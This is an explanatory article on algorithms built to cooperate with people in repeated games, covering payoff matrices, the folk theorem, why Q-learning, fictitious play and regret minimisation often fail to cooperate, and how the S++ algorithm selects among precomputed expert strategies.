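# Algorithms that cooperate with people in repeated games

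## Repeated games and what counts as cooperation

Algorithms that cooperate with people in repeated games are programs that play the same strategic game with a person many times, when the two players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two firms that set prices in the same market every week play such a game, as do two farmers who draw on one well. The program has to start and maintain cooperation with a partner it does not know, without becoming easy to exploit. "Partner" here means the other player, human or machine, even when the two are in conflict.

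Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Cooperating with machines* that the milestones of artificial intelligence have mostly come from defeating people at games such as chess, poker and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, or from helping people as teammates with a shared goal. For games between these extremes, where the players' interests only partly align, researchers have used other designs: programs that choose among ready-made strategies, programs that model a partner's motives or learning, and more recently large language models.

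### A single round

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns everyone a payoff for every combination of actions. When two players move at the same moment, a payoff matrix holds the whole rule: one player picks the row, the other picks the column, and the cell gives the payoff of each. The most familiar example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018), in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People*, had volunteers play it with these payoffs, the row player's first:

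| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| **Defect** | 100, 0 | 20, 20 |

A player's best response is the action that earns the most given the partner's action. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 100 and cooperating earns 60. If the partner defects, defecting earns 20 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting is therefore the best response to either action.

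A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This game's only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 20 when both could have had 60.

### Why repetition matters

In a repeated game, the same players play many rounds together and see what happened in earlier rounds. A complete run with one partner is called a supergame. A strategy is a rule that chooses each move based on the history so far, so a player can respond to what its partner did in previous rounds.

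The simplest rule of this kind is grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever. Suppose both players use it, and let *p* be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. A player who keeps cooperating expects 60 + 60*p* + 60*p*² + …, which sums to 60/(1 − *p*). A player who defects now takes 100 in this round and 20 in every later one. Cooperation is at least as good when

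60/(1 − *p*) ≥ 100 + 20*p*/(1 − *p*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives 60 ≥ 100 − 80*p*, and so *p* ≥ 0.5. A player who defects gains 40 once and loses 40 in each later round, so defection has no advantage once the player can expect at least one more round on average. This threshold is low, since a supergame at *p* = 0.5 lasts only two rounds on average.

For cooperation to last, the players must not know which round is the final one. If both know, they have reason to defect in that round, because they can't be punished later. Expecting this, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oudah and colleagues left the number of rounds unknown to both players.

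Grim trigger is one of a family of trigger strategies, which keep to an offered outcome and punish the partner for departing from it. Tit for tat, a related strategy, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Its punishment is milder because it ends when the partner returns to cooperation, so deterring defection requires a higher probability that the game continues. Someone who defects once against tit for tat and then cooperates earns 100 and 0 over two rounds instead of 60 and 60. Defecting gains nothing if 60 + 60*p* is at least 100, which requires a continuation probability *p* of at least two thirds.

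Another classic rule, win-stay lose-shift, is based on the player's own payoff. The player repeats the last move after a good result (60 or 100 in this game) and changes it after a poor one (20 or 0). This rule recovers from an accidental defection better than tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they begin alternating between payoffs of 100 and 0, an average of 50 each. After the same mistake, two win-stay lose-shift players both defect for one round, get 20 each, and return to cooperation. But against a partner who always defects, a win-stay lose-shift player keeps returning to cooperation and averages 10, while steady defection would have earned 20.

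### Too many equilibria

Two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium once *p* passes 0.5. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of *p*, because neither gains by cooperating alone. Many other arrangements are equilibria too, and describing them precisely requires the maximin value, which is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the maximin value is 20, because defecting guarantees 20 and cooperating guarantees nothing.

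The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, describes the full range of equilibrium payoffs. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) gives an informal version, in which every pair of average payoffs that the players could produce together, and that gives each of them more than its maximin value, is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. The construction generalises grim trigger. The players follow an agreed sequence of moves, and if one of them departs from it, the other holds that player down to its maximin value from then on. Where a supergame may stop after any round, the continuation probability must be high enough for this threat to deter departures.

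The theorem explains how self-interested players can cooperate, but it also covers outcomes that are not cooperative. For example, the row player might defect in every second round while the column player always cooperates, giving average payoffs of 80 and 30. Both exceed 20, and with a continuation probability of 0.85 neither player gains by deviating, because the column player's alternative is permanent punishment at 20. This exploitation is therefore an equilibrium, just as the even split is. The definition of equilibrium does not favour either one, and Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, note that it is generally unclear how to select the best equilibrium. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

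One response is to compute a good equilibrium in advance. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote, 2012) uses the folk theorem to do this. Its algorithm searches for the fairest of the efficient outcomes, those where neither player can gain without the other losing, and backs it with threats where possible. This works well if both players run the same calculation, but a human partner has not run it and may hold out for the 80–30 split, or defect first because they expect betrayal. An algorithm for human partners therefore has to learn during play which equilibrium is achievable.

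### A yardstick for cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone knows which move is the cooperative one. Most other games have no such obvious move, so researchers who want to count how often two players cooperate need a more general definition. Crandall and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises (*u*₁ − *m*₁)(*u*₂ − *m*₂), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the players' average payoffs and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their maximin values. Using a product favours balanced gains, since it falls to zero if either player gains nothing over their maximin value.

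In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the highest product, as expected, at 40 × 40 = 1,600. If the players took turns defecting against a cooperator, they would average 50 each, for a product of 30 × 30 = 900. Mutual defection gives a product of zero.

Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Oudah and colleagues used these payoffs:

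| | Insist | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | 0, 0 | 100, 33 |
| **Yield** | 33, 100 | 84, 84 |

In Chicken, a player's best response is to insist against a partner who yields (100 beats 84) and to yield to one who insists (33 beats 0). If neither player randomises, a single round therefore has two equilibria, and each player prefers the one in which they insist. Yielding guarantees at least 33 and insisting guarantees nothing, so the maximin value is 33. The product of the two players' gains over that value is highest when both yield, at 51 × 51 = 2,601, compared with 67 × 0 = 0 at either one-round equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in Chicken therefore means that both players yield and get 84 each, even though either could get 100 by insisting while the other yields.

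Oudah and colleagues also score "partner cooperation", counting a partner as cooperating in a round if its move gave the algorithm the highest payoff available, given the algorithm's own move. In Chicken, an algorithm that bullies its partner into yielding by refusing to yield itself gets a perfect score. This is a fair way to measure influence, as they intended, but it counts bullied partners as cooperating along with willing ones. Defining cooperation by the bargaining solution excludes the bullied partners.

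Nor is the bargaining solution neutral between ideas of fairness, though symmetric games hide the fact. Another of the games in the same study, which Oudah and colleagues call Endless, treats the two players differently:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 33, 67 | 67, 100 |
| **B** | 0, 33 | 100, 0 |

Both maximin values are 33. The bargaining solution is A with Y in every round, which pays the row player 67 and the column player 100. A row player who prefers equal payoffs might propose to take the 100 in one round out of four, which would bring both averages to about 75. This outcome is also efficient, and it is hard to call the proposal uncooperative, but under the usual definition it is a departure from cooperation.

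In the games that experimenters have mostly used, players who cooperate by this definition tend to earn more. In the last of their three studies with people, Crandall and colleagues found a correlation of 0.909 between a player's payoffs and the share of rounds spent at the bargaining solution. The correlation is probably high partly because of the choice of games, since the solution gives both players high payoffs in all three games. Crandall and colleagues still treat total payoff as the final test of an algorithm and mutual cooperation as a supporting one.

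### Taking turns, and talking about it

Cooperation need not be a single outcome repeated. In the Alternator Game, which Oudah and colleagues also used, each player has three actions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40, 40 | 30, 45 | 40, 100 |
| **B** | 45, 30 | 10, 10 | 70, 35 |
| **C** | 100, 40 | 35, 70 | 0, 0 |

In any one round, the highest equal payoff the players can get is 40 each. If they alternate between the two cells that give one player 100 and the other 40, each averages 70. This alternation is the Nash bargaining solution. A player can guarantee itself 30 by always choosing A, or about 31 by sometimes choosing C instead. Alternating takes some restraint, because the player due to receive 40 could switch to B and get 70 at once, which would cut the partner's payoff from 100 to 35.

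Alternation requires players to settle who goes first, a problem that doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The game is symmetric, so the payoffs don't determine who that should be, and if both players try for the 100, they get nothing. Players can use cheap talk, messages that bind nobody and change neither the payoffs nor the temptations, to point to one of the many equilibria. In the experiments, both players send their messages at the start of a round, each without first seeing the other's. Crandall and colleagues cite earlier research in which cheap talk increased cooperation between people, and their algorithm S# grew out of that observation.

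Many real interactions take more than one move to complete. In a repeated stochastic game, each round is a sequence of moves through several states, beginning in a fixed start state. In each state, both players choose an action and receive a payoff. The current state and the two actions determine the probability of each possible next state. The round ends when the players reach a goal state, and then a new round begins. The matrix games above are the special case with a single state.

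Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, the preprint of the 2018 paper, illustrate the idea with the Block Game. Two players take turns picking from nine numbered blocks until each holds three. A valid set is worth the sum of its numbers, and an invalid set loses points. The players can divide the blocks equally for 18 points each. They can also alternate, which is the bargaining solution: one player collects the best set for 40 while the other gets 10, and they swap roles in the next round, for an average of 25 each. A player defects by taking a block the partner needs, and the partner can retaliate in the same round by spoiling the defector's set. The strategic problem is much like that of the Alternator Game, but a player has to recognise cooperation from a series of moves, and a single unhelpful pick may be an attack or a mistake.

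### The 144 types of 2×2 game

We can count all the different situations an algorithm might meet in games with two players and two actions each. Suppose each player ranks the four outcomes from worst to best without ties. Each player then has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 games. As Marris and colleagues explain, many of these differ only in the order of the rows and columns. Merging them leaves 144 types, or 78 if games that only swap the two players' roles count as one. Researchers arrange the 144 types in a 12 × 12 grid called the "periodic table" of 2×2 games, which Crandall and colleagues adopted as their benchmark.

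Research has concentrated on a small part of this table. The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes are all symmetric, and only 12 of the 144 types are. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) used the same table to build *TMGBench*, a test of strategic reasoning for language models. Leaving out randomised strategies, they count 108 types with one equilibrium, 18 with two and 18 with none. With randomised strategies included, every finite game has at least one equilibrium. Endless is one of the 18 types with none. From any cell, one of the players does better by switching strategy, and these switches form a cycle around the matrix.

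A rule that works well in one type of game can fail badly in a neighbouring type. Against a partner who never cooperates, tit for tat retaliates by defecting too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this protects its user, who earns 20 a round instead of 0. In Chicken, it leaves its user with 0 a round indefinitely, when yielding would earn 33, although the two games differ only in the order of each player's two lowest payoffs. In the Alternator Game, which has three actions and so falls outside the table, two tit-for-tat players who both start with A keep playing A and earn 40 each instead of the possible 70. In Endless, a player cannot copy the partner because the two players' actions do not correspond. Crandall and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared 25 algorithms. A generalised tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift succeeded in Prisoner's Dilemmas but not consistently across the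 table, and did especially poorly in long games because they do not adapt to the partner.

Even the full table covers only some of the possible games. Allowing ties raises the number of types from 144 to 1,413, by the count that Marris and colleagues cite. The table also records only the order of the payoffs, while the bargaining solution depends on their size, as Crandall and colleagues note in the preprint. For instance, if the reward for lone defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 100 to 160, the game keeps its place in the table because the order of the payoffs is unchanged. But taking turns at defecting now averages 80 each, compared with 60 from steady cooperation, so alternation becomes the cooperative solution. An algorithm that had learned "in a Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate" would miss a quarter of the available payoff.

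### Three demands on an algorithm

Crandall and colleagues set three requirements for a program meant to cooperate with people. The first is generality, which means the program must do well in many different games, including ones its designers did not anticipate. The designers therefore cannot specify in advance which move is cooperative, and the program has to work that out from each game's payoffs.

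The algorithm must also do well with many different partners without knowing beforehand how they behave, an ability called flexibility. It has to deter partners who would exploit it and win over those who defect only out of distrust. These goals can conflict because the two kinds of partner can look exactly alike in the early rounds. Grim trigger would respond to both with permanent defection, while an algorithm that forgave everything would work with the distrustful partner but let the other exploit it. The partner is also learning, so what the algorithm discovers about it may soon be out of date.

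Finally, the program must learn quickly. It can play copies of itself for 50,000 rounds, but a person will not play that long. The first study in which Crandall and colleagues paired people with algorithms used games of a little over 50 rounds. A program that is still experimenting at round 40 has used up most of the game and quite possibly lost its partner's goodwill. It has a few dozen rounds at most to find a workable arrangement, and each experiment is a real move that the partner sees and may punish.

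## Why most learning algorithms fail to cooperate

Most standard learning algorithms treat the partner as part of a fixed environment, estimate its behaviour, and exploit that behaviour as well as they can. This assumption fails in a repeated game because the partner reacts to the algorithm's moves and is often learning too. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which learning agents frequently ended up not cooperating in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The assumption causes different problems in Q-learning, fictitious play and regret minimisation. Fixed rules such as generous tit for tat fail because they do not learn.

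### Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a state and an action. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the state is usually the outcome of the previous round. CD, for instance, means that the learner cooperated and the partner defected. Each entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future payoff from choosing action *a* in state *s*. The learner normally picks the action with the higher entry, but with some probability it moves at random, so that it keeps trying both actions. After each round, it updates the one entry it has just used:

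*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [payoff + *δ* × (highest entry in the next state)]

The learning rate *α* sets how much one round changes the estimate. The discount factor *δ* sets how much future payoffs count, and plays the same role as the continuation probability.

Suppose that *α* is 0.5, *δ* is 0.9, all entries start at zero and the first state is CC. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (60 each for mutual cooperation, 20 each for mutual defection, 100 and 0 when only one defects), four exploratory rounds might go like this:

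| Round | State | Learner, partner | Payoff | Entry that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | D, C | 100 | Defect after CC: 0 → 50 |
| 2 | DC | D, D | 20 | Defect after DC: 0 → 10 |
| 3 | DD | C, C | 60 | Cooperate after DD: 0 → 52.5 |
| 4 | CC | C, D | 0 | Cooperate after CC: stays at 0 |

In round 3, the next state is CC, where the learner's best entry is 50, so it adds 0.9 × 50 to the payoff of 60. Half of the resulting 105 is 52.5. Defecting after mutual cooperation now has a higher entry than cooperating.

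The partner may have defected in round 2 to punish the learner for defecting in round 1, but the learner records the low payoff under a different entry from the one for its round 1 defection. The punishment can affect that earlier entry only when the learner defects from mutual cooperation again and looks up the value of the state that follows.

Enough repetition solves this problem when the partner's strategy is fixed. If the partner plays tit for tat, the correct values after mutual cooperation are 600 for cooperating and 586 for defecting once and then returning to cooperation. The learner will eventually cooperate, although it needs a lot of experience to detect such a small difference.

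A partner that is also learning does not stay fixed for that long. As *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes it, each learner's environment consists of the game and the partner's current strategy. This environment is stationary at any given moment but changes whenever the partner's strategy does. Early on, both learners move mostly at random, so neither punishes defection. Against a random partner, defecting earns 60 a round on average and cooperating earns 30, so each learner correctly learns that defecting earns more. Once both defect, defecting is still the best reply. Opponent-shaping algorithms account for how their own moves change what the partner learns, but ordinary Q-learning does not.

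*Kant-Q* (2026) reports an experiment in which independent Q-learners played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 300,000 steps, exploring at random half of the time, and learned always to defect. Their payoff was 1 per round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Learners that each received the average of both players' payoffs did cooperate, but this reward is poorly suited to a program that has to play with strangers. When the partner defects, the average payoff is 2.5 if the program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so the program would keep cooperating with someone who always exploits it.

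### Q-learners and people in the same game

Q-learners sometimes learn to cooperate. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Q-learners with pairs of people in the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. No person played against an algorithm. Mutual defection gave each player 25, and a lone defector got 50 while the partner got 12. The reward *R* for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the continuation probability ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. The researchers recruited 240 participants for the four conditions with the higher rewards and longer games, and took the human data for the other eight from earlier experiments.

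This table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, with people first and algorithms second:

| Continuation probability | *R* = 32 | *R* = 40 | *R* = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 45 / 3 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 0 | 60 / 0.4 | 68 / 31 |
| 0.90 | 36 / 9 | 80 / 39 | 89 / 66 |
| 0.95 | 52 / 38 | 83 / 55 | 88 / 60 |

A higher reward and a higher continuation probability generally raised cooperation in both groups. People cooperated more in all twelve conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

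The gaps also appear in games where cooperation can be rational. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in every condition except the top left, where the continuation probability is too low. At *R* = 40 and a continuation probability of 0.75, a player does better with grim trigger than with constant defection if the partner is at least 27% likely to be using grim trigger too. People cooperated in 60% of their moves in that condition, while the algorithms almost never did.

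More exploration helped only in the most favourable games. With fifty times as much exploration, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people did at a continuation probability of 0.95 and rewards of 40 or 48. But at *R* = 40 and a probability of 0.9, their cooperation fell from 39% to about 20%. This fits the explanation above, since a learner whose partner explores for longer has more time to learn that defection goes unpunished.

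People and the algorithms also used different strategies to cooperate. In the four conditions with the higher rewards and longer games, tit for tat, grim trigger and close variants accounted for 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. The algorithms hardly ever learned grim trigger. They settled on constant defection, win-stay lose-shift, tit for tat, or a rule that Kasberger and colleagues named win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players using this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At *R* = 48 and a continuation probability of 0.95, 64% of the algorithms learned it, so they cooperated less than at 0.9.

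The four-round trace shows how this rule can begin. By chance, the learner came to prefer cooperating after mutual defection and defecting after mutual cooperation. If both learners make this switch at about the same time, both are rewarded for cooperating after mutual defection, which reinforces the habit. The resulting cooperation is fragile. At *R* = 48, a partner who always defects against win-shift lose-shift averages 37.5, slightly more than the 36.5 from following the cycle, and the exploited player's average drops to 18.5.

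The algorithms in these results each trained with only one partner. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched them at random within groups of ten, as experimenters do with people, win-shift lose-shift disappeared. Grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy, but cooperation stayed below 10% except at a continuation probability of 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48. This result is more relevant to programs meant for the public, which will also meet many different partners.

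This kind of learning would in any case take too many rounds to use with people. Training stopped when neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. That criterion is deliberately strict, and much of the learning happens sooner. The probability of a random move falls below 1% after about 8,800 rounds in the baseline version and about 440,000 with the heaviest exploration. In a 50-round game with a person, the baseline learner would still have a more than 97% chance of moving at random in the last round. The human participants played at most 15 supergames, which lasted 20 rounds on average at a continuation probability of 0.95. At *R* = 48 and a continuation probability of 0.9, their cooperation rate rose from 73% of moves in the first supergame to 99% in the last.

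### Fictitious play

Fictitious play learns much faster because it estimates only how often the partner chooses each action. It assumes that the partner's next move will follow the frequencies of past moves and plays the best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defects from the first round on, because defecting is the best response whatever the frequencies are.

Fictitious play keeps only totals of the partner's moves, so it can't detect even a regular pattern like the one that can arise in Chicken. With the payoffs given earlier, insisting is the better reply if the partner has yielded in more than about 67% of rounds. Suppose that two fictitious players both yield in the first round. Each then predicts that the other will yield again, so both insist and get nothing. Both go back to yielding until the share of yields passes 67% again, and then both insist. They average about 57 a round,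 compared with 84 if both always yielded.

A better version counts separately how the partner moves after each possible outcome of the previous round. Crandall (2014) used such a learner in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*. It computes the reply with the best long-run payoff, so it can learn that tit for tat rewards cooperation, and cooperate with it. But it still treats the partner's rule as fixed. Following earlier work, Crandall calls such algorithms followers. Leaders, by contrast, act so that the partner's best response produces the outcome they are aiming for. If a leader always insists in Chicken, the follower learns to yield and accept a payoff of 33. When two followers play each other, neither tries to steer the other toward a better outcome than the one they already have.

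### Regret minimisation

Regret-minimising algorithms compare what they earned with what their best single option would have earned, without making predictions about the partner. An option can be one action or a complete strategy. Exp3, a well-known algorithm of this type, gives every option a weight and chooses at random, favouring options with higher weights. After each round, it raises the weight of the option it used, by more if the payoff was high or if that option had been unlikely to be chosen.

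If *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ are the player's and the partner's moves in round *t*, and *u* is the player's payoff, then total regret is

max over options *φ* of Σ *u*(*φ*, *b*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ).

A no-regret algorithm guarantees that the per-round average of this quantity falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the partner does. But both sums use the same partner moves *b*ₜ, so the quantity is calculated as if the partner would have made the same moves had the player acted differently.

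Crandall shows the consequence with 20 rounds against tit for tat in the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. In the units used here, a player who always defects earns 100 once and 20 nineteen times, an average of 24. The partner's recorded moves are one cooperation and nineteen defections. Against those moves, constant cooperation would have earned a total of 60 instead of 480, so the defector has no regret. A player who always cooperates earns 60 a round but has a regret of 40 a round, because defecting against the partner's twenty recorded cooperations would have earned 100 each time. Always defecting therefore produces less regret than always cooperating, even though it earns less than half as much.

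This applies beyond tit for tat. Suppose the only options are to cooperate or to defect. Each time the player cooperates, its regret at not having defected grows by 40 if the partner cooperated and by 20 if the partner defected. Average regret is therefore at least 20 times the share of rounds in which the player cooperated. An algorithm can bring it down to zero only by giving up cooperation almost entirely, and two players who always defect both have zero regret.

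Crandall proposes a different measure, which he calls disappointment. It replaces the partner's recorded moves in the first sum with the moves the partner would have made if the player had followed option *φ* from the start. In the example, the constant cooperator has no disappointment and the constant defector has 36 per round, so the measure ranks them by their earnings.

A player cannot calculate its disappointment during a game because it does not know how the partner would have reacted to other moves. No algorithm can guarantee that disappointment will be low, either. Crandall proves this with the example of a partner who cooperates for 100 rounds and then keeps cooperating only if the player's first 100 moves matched a secret sequence. A player that happened to follow the sequence could defect profitably from then on, but no algorithm can know the sequence in advance.

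Regret is still a sensible measure when the partner's behaviour does not depend on the player's. Crandall and colleagues note that minimising regret is central to world-champion poker programs. In Crandall's simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, lower regret went with higher payoffs against three of four learning partners. Against the fourth, an algorithm called S that switches strategy when its payoffs are too low, players with higher regret earned substantially more. In Chicken, lower regret went with higher payoffs against only one of the four.

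Crandall also compared Exp3 with three other algorithms that choose among strategies, in ten games against twelve partners. Exp3 had the highest average disappointment against every partner over the first 1,000 rounds. It could choose strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection, so its poor results came from how it chose among its options.

### Fixed rules with a short memory

A memory-one rule does not learn, so it avoids the problems of learning. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In tit for tat, each probability is either 0 or 1. In generous tit for tat, a player cooperates with probability *g* after the other player defects. If *g* is one quarter, two players using this rule who fall into alternating defections after a mistake return to mutual cooperation in four rounds on average.

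The right amount of generosity depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, if a strategy forgives a share *g* of defections, a partner who defects once and then cooperates earns 100 + 60*g* over two rounds, compared with 120 from steady cooperation. A patient partner can therefore gain by defecting if the strategy forgives more than one third of defections. With the payoffs that Kasberger and colleagues used at *R* = 32, the same calculation gives a limit of one tenth.

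A fixed rule also repeats the same mistake indefinitely. With *g* at one quarter, generous tit for tat earns 15 a round against a constant defector, who earns 40. Defecting every round would earn 20. The user could see within a few dozen rounds that forgiveness is not working, but the rule does not store that information.

### A comparison of 25 algorithms

Crandall and colleagues tested all of these approaches against each other. They ran 25 algorithms across the 144 types of 2×2 game, in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and ranked them on six measures:

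- the average payoff across all games and partners
- the percentage of partners against which the algorithm earned more than any other
- the worst relative score against any partner
- the share of a simulated population using the algorithm over 10,000 generations, in which more successful algorithms spread
- the results of two kinds of elimination tournament, which count as two measures

Six measures at three lengths give each algorithm 18 ranks. The following table shows a selection:

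| Algorithm | Rank by average payoff at 100 / 1,000 / 50,000 rounds | Mean of all 18 ranks | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.2 | 1, 2 |
| Manipulator | 3 / 2 / 3 | 3.7 | 2, 8 |
| Bully | 3 / 2 / 1 | 4.8 | 1, 20 |
| Fictitious play | 2 / 8 / 14 | 8.1 | 1, 16 |
| Q-learning | 17 / 17 / 7 | 14.4 | 4, 20 |
| Generous tit for tat | 11 / 14 / 22 | 15.3 | 8, 23 |
| Exp3 | 19 / 23 / 11 | 17.2 | 6, 25 |
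| Win-stay lose-shift | 9 / 17 / 24 | 17.6 | 9, 25 |
| Random moves | 24 / 25 / 25 | 24.4 | 23, 25 |

The effect of game length matches the weaknesses described above. Q-learning rose from 17th place to 7th when it had 50,000 rounds to learn in. Generous tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift, which never adapt, fell in the rankings as games got longer. Fictitious play did very well over 100 rounds but less well in longer games. Only the shortest games come close to a realistic length for play with people, and in those Q-learning and Exp3 both ranked in the bottom half on average payoff.

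The ranking measures the payoffs each algorithm earned, not how well it cooperated. Bully, a leader that holds out for an outcome favourable to itself, came third overall, partly because many of the other algorithms were followers that would give in. All the partners were programs, and a person who feels bullied may well refuse to yield even if that lowers their own payoff. The ranking also included two algorithms closely related to S++, which Crandall had developed himself. A different set of opponents could change the order, although Crandall and colleagues report that S++ performed well in each class of game and against each class of algorithm.

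S++, which chooses among ready-made strategies according to the payoff it expects from each, came first in 15 of the 18 rankings and second in the other three. Many of the learning algorithms needed thousands of rounds to start cooperating, if they ever did, while S++ usually began cooperating with a copy of itself within relatively few rounds.

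## S++: choosing among strategies by what payoff to expect

Before the first round, S++ uses the game's payoffs to compute a small set of complete strategies, called experts. During play, it uses a selection rule to choose which expert to follow and when to switch. Crandall introduced S++ in the paper that proposed disappointment as an alternative to regret.

This design lets S++ learn quickly. If a player has two actions in every situation it can distinguish, each additional situation doubles the number of possible strategies, and the history of play creates many situations. No algorithm can search that many strategies in 50 rounds, but S++ only has to find out which of its experts works with its current partner. Crandall and colleagues used a version with thirteen experts in their studies with people, and this section describes that version unless otherwise noted.

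### Computing the possible compromises

Ten of the thirteen experts are built around compromises between the players, so S++ begins by solving Markov decision processes to work out which compromises the game allows. In a Markov decision process, a single decision-maker chooses an action in each state, receives a payoff, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Solving it means finding the action in each state that leads to the highest expected total payoff.

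A game has two decision-makers, but S++ treats it as if one planner chose both players' moves. The planner's payoff is a weighted sum,

*y* = *ω* *r*₁ + (1 − *ω*) *r*₂,

where *r*₁ is the payoff of S++, *r*₂ is the partner's, and the weight *ω* lies between 0 and 1. The value of a pair of moves *a* in state *s* is then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *y*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *V*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, *P* is the probability of reaching each one, and *V* is the value of the best pair of moves there. Each weight produces one joint plan, and different weights favour different players.

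One example is the 0-1-3-5 Prisoner's Dilemma, which is named after its four payoffs and is the game used earlier with every payoff divided by 20. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the partner gets 0. Because the game has only one state, the planner picks the cell with the highest weighted sum. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 at any weight, while a lone defection by S++ is worth 5*ω*. The planner picks the lone defection by S++ when *ω* is above 0.6, the partner's lone defection when *ω* is below 0.4, and mutual cooperation in between. This gives three plans, with payoffs of (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 3).

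S++ then adds plans that alternate between two of these from round to round. Alternating between (5, 0) and (3, 3) averages (4, 1.5), alternating between (0, 5) and (3, 3) averages (1.5, 4), and taking turns defecting alone, (5, 0) then (0, 5), averages (2.5, 2.5). An alternation can be worse for both players than a plan already on the list, as the last one is worse than repeating (3, 3). S++ leaves out longer cycles because a partner would have trouble recognising them.

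S++ keeps five compromises from this list. One is the plan closest to equal payoffs, here (3, 3). Two more, one for each player, give that player as much as possible while the other still gets at least its maximin value, here (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 4). S++ chooses the last two to be as far as possible from the others, so that the five cover a range of deals.

The same procedure works in games with many states. *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) applies it to a game with 2,033 states in which two players share a small electricity supply and each round is one day. There is too little power for every task, and some of the most valuable tasks are possible only if the other player limits its own use. A weight of 0.1 gives average payoffs of (11.3, 40.0) and a weight of 0.3 gives (36.8, 32.7), so alternating between the two plans gives about (24.1, 36.4).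 Although the game is far more complicated than a Prisoner's Dilemma, S++ has a similar choice among a handful of deals, some fair and some favouring one side.

### The thirteen experts

Each of the five compromises yields two experts. One is a trigger strategy with that compromise as its offer, and the other is a follower, which plays its part of the compromise but never punishes. A follower is useful when the partner is already enforcing that compromise.

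A trigger strategy punishes by holding the partner's payoff as low as it can. It stops once the partner's total since the deviation is below what the partner would have earned by keeping to the offer. Suppose that S++ offers mutual cooperation in the 0-1-3-5 game and the partner defects once, then goes on defecting to protect itself:

| Round | S++, partner | Partner's total | Total if it had cooperated |
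|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | D, D | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | D, D | 7 | 9 |

After one round of punishment the partner has only broken even, so S++ punishes it for a second round. The partner is then 2 points behind, and S++ returns to cooperation in round 4. If the partner instead cooperates in round 2, it scores 0 in that round and has 5 points instead of the 6 it could have had, so the punishment ends after one round. The partner therefore loses fewer points by accepting the punishment than by resisting it, but an algorithm that cannot send messages cannot explain this.

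In games with several states, S++ is more lenient. It punishes only if a deviation has lowered its expected payoff for the rest of the round and its expected payoff for the whole round is now below its recent average. Payoffs in these games can be uncertain, and Crandall found that leniency sometimes prevents cycles of unnecessary punishment.

The three remaining experts do not depend on a compromise. The maximin strategy guarantees the maximin value. A model-based learner estimates how often the partner takes each action in each situation, plays the best reply, and sometimes moves at random. The third expert, Bouncer, chooses the action that keeps the expected gap between the two players' payoffs as small as possible, even if that lowers its own payoff. Crandall added it to make deviations unprofitable in the first place, because many learning algorithms cannot connect a punishment with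 the move that provoked it, as in the Q-learning example.

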